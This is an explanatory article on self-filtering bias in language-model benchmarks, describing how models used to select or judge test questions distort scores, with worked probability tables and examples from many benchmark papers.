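# Self-filtering bias in language-model benchmarks

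## How models are used to choose test questions

Self-filtering bias is a distortion in benchmark scores. It arises when a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, helps to choose the questions of a test and then takes that test itself. Suppose a research team gives 1,000 questions to one model, which gets 700 right. The team throws those 700 away, names the other 300 the "hard" subset, and publishes them with a table of results in which the same model scores close to zero. A reader could easily take that number for a discovery about the model's limits. Mostly it repeats the selection rule: the team kept these 300 questions because the model had failed them. (A second attempt can turn out differently from the first, which is why the score lands near zero and rarely on it.)

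### Questions, gold answers and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models. Each question has a gold answer, the one the benchmark counts as correct. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the gold answer is Michio Sugeno. In SimpleQA, the grader is a second language model, which marks each response by comparing it with the gold answer. Accuracy is the share of questions marked correct, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 38.2 percent. Because accuracy measures agreement with the gold answers, it measures correctness only to the extent that the gold answers are right and the grader works.

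A model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers sometimes ask it several times. The model's solve rate on that question is the share of attempts it gets right.

The model's answers also depend on the prompt. In zero-shot testing, the prompt contains only the question and some instructions, while few-shot testing adds a few worked examples. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, sets aside five examples per subject for few-shot prompts (Wolfe, *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*).

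### Why builders discard questions

Benchmarks become less useful as models improve, because high scores leave little room to tell a good model from a better one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 2025 the best models scored above 90 percent on MMLU. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 reasoning tasks. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, replaced Humanity's Last Exam in its index with a refined version of 1,000 questions and cut saturated questions from another test. It also adopted a hard subset of the science test CritPt v2, made up of 40 of the 70 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

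The other reason to remove easy questions is cost. A question that every model solves costs as much to run as any other but doesn't help distinguish between models. Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) built *KMMMU*, a benchmark of 3,466 Korean exam questions with images, and ran nine commercial models only on its hard subset of 627 questions to limit costs. This saves a lot of money, but it leaves those nine models with no full-benchmark scores to compare with their low scores on the hard subset.

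Dropping only the questions that every model solves does little to make a benchmark harder. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tried this, and top scores moved by 0.6 to 3.0 percent. To leave models substantial room to improve, benchmark builders have to remove more questions and select the ones that models fail.

HellaSwag, a commonsense test from 2019, used models to select difficult wrong options for its questions, though not to select the questions themselves. In 2024, MMLU-Pro ran eight models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that most of them answered correctly. SimpleQA (2024) and Humanity's Last Exam (2025) also used models to choose questions. GPQA, a graduate-level science test, filtered its questions with people instead, which takes more labour than most benchmark builders can afford. Its 198-question "Diamond" set contains questions on which two experts agreed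 with the gold answer and at most one of three skilled non-experts answered correctly, even with web access and over half an hour on average.

### From candidate pool to published score

Benchmark builders start by collecting more questions than they need. Lee and colleagues gathered 68,214 questions from Korean civil-service papers, technical qualifications and olympiads. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for Humanity's Last Exam. For *ARCH-B*, Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026) used a program to assemble 2,200 picture puzzles about buildings. Language models can also write candidates, but *OpenTWBench* found that asking a model for questions with a certain property, such as difficulty, does not produce that property, so its builders rely on filtering to decide which candidates to keep.

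A model gains influence over the test at the stage where questions are discarded. A filter model is any model whose answers or judgements decide which questions stay, and it can play two quite different roles.

One is the quality filter, which removes questions that look unclear, invalid or wrongly answered. The filter model's output is a verdict on the question: keep, drop or revise. What it receives varies:

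- **Question only.** The model can notice a missing unit or a double meaning. To say anything about correctness it has to work out the answer itself, so its own ability can leak into the verdict.
- **Question with source.** The model can check whether the document supports the answer. In *KMMMU* five human annotators did this job, comparing each item with the original exam paper.
- **Question with gold answer.** The model judges a finished pair. For *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each question beside its answer checklist and applied six grounds for rejection, one being that the question gave the checklist away. The developers behind the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) dropped a question if a model, given the gold answer, judged that answer invalid.

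The other use of models is the difficulty filter, in which the filter model receives only the question and answers it, without assessing the question itself. A grader compares the response with the gold answer, and the benchmark builder applies a rule to the marks to decide whether to keep the question. *EuroExec* measured difficulty separately, after the quality check. One model answered each question, and a second model checked the answer against the checklist. The second model came from a different family so that it would not favour its own work. The difficulty score was determined by the share of checklist items that the answer covered. Questions that remain after a filter are called its survivors. A benchmark's hard subset is the set of questions it labels as difficult, which are usually the survivors of a difficulty filter.

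Human review can come before or after questions are filtered for difficulty. Lee and colleagues checked their whole pool before filtering it. Phan and colleagues filtered first. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts to defeat the models, and only the roughly 13,000 questions that succeeded went to expert reviewers, whose work led to the 2,500 in the release. Filtering first saves expert time, but defective questions then make up a larger share of what reviewers see. Phan and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, though they later ran audits and a public search for errors.

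All these choices are fixed once a benchmark is released. The difficulty labels in *OpenTWBench* come from seven openly downloadable models as they stood in August 2026. Its leaderboard has since grown to 108 models, and the best are now too strong for the benchmark's difficulty range. A benchmark can also filter its questions more than once. *KMMMU* consists of questions that four models failed, and its hard subset contains those that three further models also failed.

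In the last step, researchers test models on the finished benchmark, often including the models that filtered it. Four of the models that screened Humanity's Last Exam scored between 2.7 and 8.0 percent on the finished version, and Phan and colleagues call these low scores "partially by design". These scores are useful to compare with those of an outside model, which took no part in the filtering and does not belong to a filter model's family. Although GPT-5 did not filter *KMMMU*'s hard subset, it does not count as an outside model there because GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, did.

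Outside models usually score lower on a hard subset too. The drop they have in common with the filter model is the shared difficulty, and any extra drop for the filter model is the filter penalty. To measure either one properly, testers need a fresh run, made up of new attempts that were not used to select the questions.

### Three rules for calling a question difficult

Benchmarks differ in what they count as a model failing a question, and the most lenient rule requires only one wrong answer. SimpleQA's question writers looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question if at least one was wrong. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of elementary tasks, gave five models four attempts each at every seed question. A single error among the twenty attempts qualified the question, and the team then built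 variants from it. If every attempt had an independent 95 percent chance of success, a question would pass that filter 64 percent of the time. Unsurprisingly, the top five models get 96 to 98 percent of the final questions right on a single attempt. The rule is sensible for a test of reliability but would be a poor way to find questions that models cannot do.

At the other extreme, every attempt must fail. *KMMMU* applied this rule one model at a time, removing whatever each model solved:

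| Filter model, in order | Questions received | Solved and removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 68,214 | 18,309 | 49,905 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 49,905 | 8,390 | 41,515 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41,515 | 18,368 | 23,147 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23,147 | 19,681 | 3,466 |

About 5 percent of the questions passed, and the last model removed 85 percent of the questions that reached it. Humanity's Last Exam used the same rule for questions with a written answer, but it kept a multiple-choice question even if one model answered it correctly, because that model might have guessed.

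A majority vote falls between the two, keeping a question only if at most half of the models answer it correctly. *ARCH-B* applied this rule with four models and kept 1,013 of its 2,200 candidate questions. For 610 of those, exactly two of the four models had answered correctly. The rule limits the panel's average score on the kept questions to 50 percent during screening, but a single model can score higher. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both on the panel and scored 78 and 71 percent on the finished benchmark.

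How much the choice matters is easy to calculate. Take four independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. The question then survives with these probabilities:

| Chance of success per attempt | One failure is enough | At most half may succeed | Every attempt must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 59% | 18% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 94% | 69% | 6% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 97% | 41% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

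Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so actual survival under the strictest rule will be higher than this.

Some benchmark builders select questions in other ways. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) ranked groups of tasks by the average score of three filter models and kept the lowest-scoring groups. Kazemi and colleagues rewrote each task until two reference models both scored below 70 percent. Beam's developers ran a strong and a weak model on each question. They kept it if the strong one led by 12.5 points or more in solve rate, or if the weak one never got it right. They reasoned that when the weak model does better, the gold answer is often plausible but wrong. But the second condition can still admit questions with wrong gold answers, because a question passes even if neither model's answers are ever marked correct.

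The choice of filter model matters as well as the rule. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step research questions, uses one model both to drive the question writing and to filter for difficulty. When the filtering was repeated with a weaker model, 78.8 percent of the questions that had passed the first filter passed again. The paper describes the filter model as a setting that fixes the hardness threshold. That is fair for the gold answers, which a program computes, but about a fifth of the questions were in the benchmark because of which model did the filtering.

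### Two meanings of "unanswerable"

Builders and readers tend to call the survivors of a strict filter unanswerable, and the word covers two different situations.

A question that one model misses might be solved by another model, or by the same model with worked examples, a search tool or a second try. Phan and colleagues looked for questions that a model missed alone but got right with web search, and removed those that were easy to look up. The answer format can also cause a model to fail. In *ARCH-B*, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned a usable answer to only 24 percent of the questions, and every unusable answer counted as wrong. If it had been used as a difficulty filter under the same conditions, about three quarters of the questions would have looked hard simply because the answers were unusable. Lee and colleagues call their hard subset a "baseline-relative stress test" and warn against reading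 it as a measure of intrinsic difficulty.

Alternatively, the question is broken, meaning that no correct solver can reliably get it marked right, because the gold answer is wrong, the wording is ambiguous or the grader is faulty. SimpleQA's quality check found questions that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. It also found one that asked when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, on which reputable sources disagree, and one that asked what year John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, although it appeared there in two different years.

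A difficulty filter cannot distinguish these situations, because both produce the same mark. A broken question is in or near the bottom row of the table of probabilities above, so it passes whichever rule is used. Parikh and García del Castillo y López therefore treated the 147 puzzles that all four models missed as suspect. After manual review and balancing, they kept 33 of them, compared with 244 of the 610 that two models had solved. A better model may later solve a question that is merely too hard for today's models, but any model that answers a broken question correctly will still be marked wrong.

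## What a model keeps and discards when it judges question quality

Benchmark builders often use a model to catch the broken questions that a difficulty filter lets through. The model can only confirm that a question is sound if it can follow the question, so it may well judge a sound question faulty when the question is too hard for it. The builders then discard that question before anyone has measured how hard it is.

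### What the filter model has to do

The number of good questions lost this way depends on how much of each problem the filter model must solve to judge it. In *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a programming benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-0528 compared each problem with the function that tests solutions and looked for mismatches, such as different function names. It treated the problem itself as correct. A model can make this comparison without being able to write the program, so the check should remove few hard problems.

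In *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B judged machine-written questions. Each question first had to pass three yes-or-no tests: its answer could not be inferable from the question, had to be verifiable, and had to be free of factual errors. The judges then scored it out of 12 on qualities such as coherence and specificity, and it needed an average of at least 8. A judge's ability matters most in the test for factual errors, because a model without the relevant knowledge has trouble telling a true but obscure answer from a mistake. A second judge helps only if it has different gaps in its knowledge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a study of how models grade short answers, points out that averaging over judges cannot remove an error they share.

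A filter model that sees the gold answer can check that answer instead of solving the problem itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a filter in which a model compares the gold answer with a common alternative. The filter drops the question if the model prefers the alternative, if neither answer meets the question's constraints (a contradictory question), or if both do (an underspecified one). This design is sensible because it looks for specific defects. But questions are often hard because they have a tempting wrong answer, and a model that would choose that answer in a test is likely to prefer it here too, so the filter can discard valid hard questions. It can also keep questions whose gold answer is wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that judges with no reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and a model checking a gold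 answer has no independent reference either.

Some builders give the filter model the source and ask it to find the answer. In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built DelegSearchBench, which tests whether models can judge when to search for information. They rejected a question if a verifier model could not recover the gold answer from the documents that contain the evidence. They attribute such failures to an ambiguous question, a wrong gold answer or insufficient evidence, but the verifier may also have made a mistake. Their results make this plausible, since most of the models they tested were sensitive to where the evidence sat in the prompt, even when all of it was there. Those tests included misleading documents, which the verifier did not see, so it should have failed less often. Human auditors later examined a sample of the questions that had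 passed, which can reveal bad questions that were kept but not good ones that were rejected.

Someone has to read the discarded questions to find the sound ones among them. *pdfQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about PDF documents, examined the questions it discarded. Its quality filters had removed 20.4 percent of the machine-written questions. The paper calls the filtering "rather conservative" and the unfiltered questions mostly valid, which suggests that some of the discarded questions were sound.

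The most damaging check is to have the filter model solve the question unaided and to treat a match with the gold answer as proof of quality. *Synthesis by Design* (2025), which generated maths problems, did this as a robustness test, counting a problem as correct if Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o had solved it. The test was meant only to check whether accuracy still fell as problems got longer, and it did. Those two models' scores on the subset would mean little, because each problem in it had already been solved by at least one of them. *SPARQ* (2025), also about generated problems, warns that problems with low solve rates can be noisy. But it counts a problem as valid when Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer matches the intended one, so a sound problem that Gemini gets wrong is treated as noise.

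Taking a vote over several attempts makes this worse for hard questions. Voting usually improves accuracy, but if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compared 64-attempt votes with single attempts for small models and found that voting hurt on the majority of hard science problems, a rate it confirmed on 151 problems held back for the purpose. In a quality filter, the same effect turns a gradual preference for easier questions into something close to a cut-off. The table gives the chance that a sound question survives when more than half of the independent attempts must match the gold answer:

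| Filter model's solve rate | One attempt | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | under 0.1% |

### How much easier checking is than solving

Quality filters are useful for hard questions only if a model can check answers that it could not have found. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *UQ*, a benchmark of 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Because these questions have no gold answers, they needed models to screen the responses. They first tested this screening on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which have gold answers. OpenAI's o3 answered 20 percent correctly, but it correctly judged other models' answers 65 percent of the time. Accuracy at judging answers also rose faster than accuracy at answering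 as models got stronger, though the trend was noisier once they added two more models.

The two percentages are not on the same scale, however. When Nie and colleagues compared checking methods on 500 answers, only 65 of the answers were correct (this follows from the accuracy, precision and recall they report). A checker that rejected everything would have been right 87 percent of the time, and none of their methods beat that. It is more informative to ask what share of the correct answers each method approved, and what share of its approvals were correct:

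| Checking method | Correct answers it approved | Approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 91% | 13% |
| o3, simple prompt | 78% | 21% |
| o3, five verdicts that must all approve | 14% | 26% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, several checks each, both must approve | 25% | 40% |

Claude's approval of an answer was almost no evidence that it was correct, since 13 percent of all the answers were correct anyway. Answers approved by the two-model method were correct at three times that rate, so checking is easier than solving, but the method achieved this by rejecting three quarters of the correct answers. A benchmark builder who used it to check gold answers would discard three quarters of the sound questions. The loss could be larger, because a model had produced every correct answer in this experiment, and gold answers that no model can produce are probably harder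 to confirm.

### What remains after both filters

Now put the two filters together, with the same model in both. It approves questions with the gold answer or the source in view, and then tries them without. Take 1,000 sound questions, with made-up but reasonable numbers:

| | Model can answer unaided | Model cannot answer unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Model can confirm the answer with help | 600, removed as easy | 250, kept as the hard subset |
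| Model cannot confirm the answer | 0 | 150, removed as faulty |

The hard subset consists of questions that this model can check against the source but cannot solve without it. Selecting these questions makes the model's zero-shot score low, as any strict difficulty filter would, and its score with the source high. The difference between the two scores therefore mostly reflects the filter and is weak evidence of how much the source helps.

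The "hard" subset also leaves out the 150 hardest questions. A stronger model may solve most of the 250, leaving no harder questions to test it on.

DelegSearchBench works similarly. After the check with documents, Yao and colleagues rejected any question that strong models could answer without documents. This is reasonable for a test of searching, because the questions should require a search, but it means that a low score without documents is not a discovery. DeonticBench, a benchmark of reasoning about rules, used o3 in both stages.

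Other benchmarks keep a wider or different band of questions. In the difficulty filter for *pdfQA*, GPT-4o mini answered each question with the whole document in view, and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers from 1 to 5. Only a 5 removed the question, so the remaining questions are ones that GPT-4o mini could not fully answer even with the source. *AutoCodeBench* had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite try each problem ten times and dropped a problem only if all ten attempts succeeded, which removed 25.1 percent of the Python problems. Such a lenient rule does much less to guarantee a low score.

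### What the difficulty figures in UQ show

Nie and colleagues started with about three million unanswered questions and used simple rules on age, views and votes to cut them to 33,916. GPT-4o then answered each question, and o4-mini read the question and answer and made five judgements, three times each. It judged, yes or no, whether the question was well defined, whether it was approachable and whether it was objective. It also estimated, as percentages, how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be correct and how likely experts were to be able to solve the question. The researchers kept a question if every yes-or-no judgement was yes and the average estimates were at most 40 percent for the answer's correctness and at most 70 percent for solvability by experts.

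This left 7,685 questions. Average solvability fell from 77.8 to 32.2 percent, and GPT-4o's answer correctness fell from 51.2 to 14.1 percent. Nie and colleagues take the drop in correctness to mean that the questions "actually became harder".

The lower averages don't show that the filter selected harder questions, because removing high-scoring questions had to lower them. Suppose o4-mini had ignored the questions and given each one a random correctness score between 0 and 100. Removing everything above 40 would still have cut the average from 50 to 20. The share of well-defined questions rose to 100 percent for the same reason, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a filter selects harder questions requires a measure of difficulty that the filter didn't use.

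The starting figure is also doubtful. These questions had gone unanswered on their sites for at least two years, yet o4-mini estimated that GPT-4o had about a 50% chance of answering correctly. Nie and colleagues also found that simple model checkers overrate answers, particularly those of models from the same developer, and OpenAI developed both o4-mini and GPT-4o.

There is better evidence that the final 500 questions, which people selected from the 7,685, are hard. They had attracted many views and votes but no answers, and that evidence doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A stricter checker built on o3 later passed 11 of DeepSeek-R1's 500 answers and 75 of o3-pro's. DeepSeek-R1 had no role in the filtering, and o3-pro was the best model tested. People reviewed answers to 91 of the questions for which at least one model's answer had passed, and accepted answers to only 10. None of GPT-4o's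 answers passed, but that is partly a result of how the questions were selected.

The model filter also changed the benchmark's mix of topics. It kept 29 percent of the science questions but only 152 of the 8,994 technology questions, which fell from 27 percent of the pool to 2 percent. The filter model, o4-mini, may have rated most of the technology questions as solvable by experts, or as poorly specified because they depended on the asker's own software. The published counts fit either explanation.

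### STaD: noise removed or hard problems removed?

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because the model it measured had not done the filtering. Its method looks for the step at which a model gets stuck. A "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits each problem into steps, solves them, and writes versions of the problem with the first step done, the first two done, and so on. The teacher then tries to solve every version, and Llama-3.3-70B marks its answers. The method discards any problem for which the teacher gets a version wrong.

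To see what this did to their datasets, An and colleagues ran IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, an outside model, before and after. On Math-Hard, a set of difficult maths problems, its accuracy rose from 36.63 to 46.44 percent while 1,324 problems became 773. The last column below follows from their counts:

| Dataset | Problems before | Problems after | Granite before | Granite after | Granite on removed problems |
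|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToT Arithmetic (dates and times) | 1,850 | 1,448 | 30.2% | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 1,176 | 88.9% | 91.2% | 69.2% |
| Math-Hard | 1,324 | 773 | 36.6% | 46.4% | 22.9% |

An and colleagues suggest in their appendix that the removed problems were "disproportionately ambiguous or noisy". In their limitations section, they also concede that the remaining Math-Hard problems "may skew easier", partly because the mix of topics shifted more there than in the other two datasets.

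The second reading is much more convincing for Math-Hard. Granite, a small model, solved 126 of the 551 removed problems, and those 126 are hard to describe as noise. If noise explained the whole rise, every removed problem would be either broken and never solved, or sound and no harder than the ones that stayed. At Granite's 46.4 percent success rate, 126 correct answers would imply about 271 sound problems. The other 280 would be broken, which is 21 percent of the original dataset. An and colleagues present no evidence of an error rate that high.

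Many of the problems were probably removed because the teacher's version of them was bad. One wrong intermediate answer is enough to disqualify a problem, and harder problems give the teacher more chances to make a mistake. Removing those problems makes sense for STaD's purpose, since a faulty breakdown cannot show where another model fails. But if the 773 problems were reused as a maths test, models would probably score higher on them than on the full set.

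### When the model writes the questions or the answers

A model that supplies the questions or gold answers tends to score too high on them. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models each generate a maths benchmark and a language-understanding benchmark, then tested all seven on every benchmark. To adjust for difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, then subtracted the same ratio on a human-made benchmark. By this measure, models were overrated on their own benchmarks by an average of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. A model with an average score on the human-made maths benchmark would therefore score about 10 percent above average on its own.

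They then isolated three possible causes:

| Cause | How Yuan and colleagues measured it | Maths | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar style | Human-written questions, reworded by the model | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable topics | The model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong gold answers | Human-written questions with the model's gold answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |

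Wrong gold answers account for 67 percent of the three effects combined in maths and 80 percent in language. These shares are rough, because the three effects add up to more than the total bias (0.137 against 0.103 in maths) and o3-mini did the annotation instead of humans, but wrong gold answers are clearly the largest effect. A model that makes a mistake when writing the gold answer tends to make it again in the test, where the grader marks it correct.

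Yuan and colleagues also prove that this must raise scores on average. Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y to some question. If the model also wrote the gold answer, the two match with probability equal to the sum of p_i(y)² over all answers. For T models, the average advantage over gold answers from a randomly chosen model in the group is:

(1 / 2T²) × Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²

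A sum of squares cannot be negative, so self-labelling never lowers the average, and it raises it unless all the models answer alike. Suppose one model answers A 90 percent of the time and B otherwise, and a second does the reverse. Whichever answer is correct, both models score 82 percent with their own gold answers, but they average 50 percent with gold answers from a random one of the two.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found a similar effect in translation, where models wrote the texts to translate, graded the translations, or did both. They measured bias as the rank a model got from its own benchmark minus the average rank it got from the other two models' benchmarks. Rank 1 is best, so a negative number means the model favoured itself. These are averages over translations into English from four languages with little training data:

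| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the texts and graded | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When a model did both the writing and the grading, it ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, and the combined bias is larger than the bias from writing alone in every case. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced a larger bias than writing and grading together. Only Claude's numbers look like a plain case of compounding, though the texts differed, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

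Xu and colleagues found that when a model had to write a reference translation along with each text, the texts became easier for models to translate. On Gemini's Bemba texts, an error score from an independent metric fell from 8.49 to 2.73. They infer that models avoid writing texts they cannot translate well. A quality filter has a similar effect, but it removes hard questions after they are written. The overall bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English, at most 0.15 in either direction, compared with up to 0.62 in Bemba and Aymara.

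### When the score goes up and when it goes down

A strict difficulty filter should outweigh the effects of all earlier steps. It removes every question the model is marked right on, including those where it repeated its own wrong gold answer, so it also removes most of the advantage the model gained from writing or labelling the questions. On the remaining questions, the model's answer differed from the gold answer, even if it wrote that gold answer itself, so its score should be low.

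The upward bias should dominate when an unrelated model runs the difficulty filter or there is none. It should be largest when the model's gold answers are often wrong and other models make different mistakes. In *SILENCER*, o3-mini judged 87.7 percent of the generated gold answers correct, leaving enough errors for a substantial bias. A model that runs only the quality filter should also gain, and should gain most if it has to solve the questions to approve them.

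The direction of the bias is harder to predict when a difficulty filter is lenient, because many questions that the filtering model can usually answer remain. If that model also wrote the gold answers, the boost from matching its own answers could roughly cancel the loss from filtering, and its score would look ordinary despite both biases. The direction can also differ between models from one developer. In *AutoCodeBench*, the selection can only lower DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's score, because the problems it always solved were removed. DeepSeek-R1 judged quality, which would, if anything, raise its score.

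## Calculating the filter model's score on questions it failed

If a benchmark keeps only the questions that the filter model failed on every selection attempt, the model scores zero on those attempts whatever its ability. Its score on a new attempt at the same questions is more informative, and a short formula predicts it.

### The formula

Let p_i be the filter model's solve rate on question i of the candidate pool, and let k be the number of selecting attempts, all of which must fail for the question to stay. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p_i. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k, which is the question's chance of surviving. The chance that it survives and that the model then gets it right on a fresh attempt is p_i(1 − p_i)^k. Averaging both quantities over the pool and dividing gives:

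expected score on a fresh run = mean of p_i(1 − p_i)^k ÷ mean of (1 − p_i)^k

This score is above zero whenever the pool contains questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The formula assumes that only chance differs between runs, so the model version, prompt and grader must stay the same. If several models filter the questions, the product of their failure probabilities replaces (1 − p_i)^k, and the p_i in front is the success probability of the model that takes the fresh run.

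### An invented pool, worked in full

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 questions of four kinds. The filter model solves each of 600 questions 95 percent of the time, each of 250 half the time, and each of 100 only 5 percent of the time. The last 50 are broken, and its answers to them are always marked wrong. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0, or 70 percent.

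| Solve rate | In the pool | Survive one failure | Of these, right on a fresh run | Survive four failures | Of these, right on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 30 | 28.5 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 125 | 62.5 | 15.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 95 | 4.8 | 81.5 | 4.1 |
| 0 (broken) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 300 | 95.8 | 147.1 | 11.9 |

Keeping only the questions that the model fails in one run leaves 30 percent of the original set. The model scored 0 on these questions in that run, but it scores 31.9 percent on them in a fresh run. Nearly a third of those correct answers come from questions that it almost always solves but happened to miss in the first run.

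The model is much less likely to fail a question four times by bad luck than once. If the filter requires four failures, only 14.7 percent of the questions remain, and the model's score on a fresh attempt drops to 8.1 percent. With ten failures, it would be 2.8 percent. A stricter filter therefore shows more accurately what the model can't do, but it never removes broken questions, and their share of the remaining questions rises from 16.7 percent after one failure to 34.0 percent after four.

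Statisticians call this rebound regression to the mean. If you select cases for an extreme result and measure them again, their scores tend to move back towards the overall average, because luck helped to produce the first result. The model's score on the 700 questions it solved on its first attempt would likewise fall, from 100 percent to 86.3 percent on a fresh run. Across both groups, its accuracy would still be 70 percent.

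The size of the rebound depends on how inconsistent the model is. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance of a model's scores into data variance, which comes from differences in solve rate between questions, and prediction variance, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. For right-or-wrong scores, prediction variance equals the mean of p_i(1 − p_i), which is also the numerator of the formula when k is 1. In the invented pool it is 0.096, and dividing it by the 30 percent error rate gives the 31.9 percent. Anyone who has measured a benchmark's prediction variance can therefore forecast the rebound before filtering.

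Wang compared over a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that prediction noise was typically larger than data noise. On the maths test MATH500, the data part of the standard error was usually less than half the prediction part. These figures concern differences between two models, so they can't be used directly in the formula, but they suggest that inconsistent answers are common enough to matter.

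Selecting for easy items can also mislead. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, selected items that at least two of five models had got wrong. Several models were close to chance on its grammar items but did well on a comparison set of 541 "non-selected" items, where their verdicts had correlations of 0.68 to 0.94 with the truth (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The paper concludes that the selected items are difficult and that the models are not generally bad at grammar. This is probably right, but the comparison set contained only items that at most one of the five models had got wrong. It is therefore easier than an ordinary sample, and the gap in scores overstates how much harder the benchmark is than everyday grammar checking.

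### When any failure is enough

Under the looser rule, a question stays if at least one of the k attempts fails. The chance of keeping it is 1 − p_i^k, which replaces (1 − p_i)^k in the numerator and denominator of the formula. With four attempts, the rule keeps 49.6 percent of the invented pool. The selecting attempts no longer score zero, because many of the kept questions have one failure and three successes. Those attempts score 39.5 percent and a fresh run scores 46.0 percent, a rebound of only 6.5 points. The fresh run's score is still well below the 70 percent on the whole pool.

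SimpleQA used this rule, which is one reason GPT-4o could still score 38.2 percent. Late in question writing, Wei and colleagues also replaced one of the four models with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier. This works because a question that GPT-3.5 gets wrong can be included even if the other three models answer it correctly.

When every tested model is also a filter model, the looser rule keeps every item that any of them got wrong, so it multiplies all their error rates by the same factor. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tests seven models as judges, which have to pick the better of two answers. Its main hard subset consists of the 245 items, out of 2,092, on which at least one judge was wrong. When the judges are scored on the same verdicts that were used to select the subset, each judge's error rate is its full-set error rate multiplied by 2,092/245, or about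 8.5. Error rates of 1 and 5 percent become 8.5 and 43 percent. The ranking can't change, and these subset scores add no information about the judges' overall accuracy beyond what the full-set scores provide.

The paper acknowledges the circularity and offers a second subset of 139 items. Gemini 2.5 Pro made these by adding a small flaw to the better answer and one or two true statements to the worse one. This is an improvement because no judge's mistakes determine which items get in, but the main results use the first subset unless the paper notes otherwise.

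### When a rerun repeats the same answers

Rerunning the model is informative only if its answers can change. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, choosing each according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most probable piece. In theory this makes its output deterministic, so every p_i is either 0 or 1. The numerator is then zero for every question, and the rerun scores 0 percent again. That score is not evidence that the questions are hard, because the model has only repeated its failures.

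Suppose that in the invented pool the model, at temperature 0, gets all 600 easy questions right, half of the 250 middling ones, and none of the rest. The filter keeps the 275 questions the model got wrong. The model scores zero on these every time the tester repeats the run at temperature 0. If the tester turns random sampling back on, it should score 24.5 percent.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the differences mainly to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, and this sometimes changes which token is most probable. A small rebound at temperature 0 may therefore reflect how busy the server was, and it is weak evidence of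 the model's solve rates under normal sampling.

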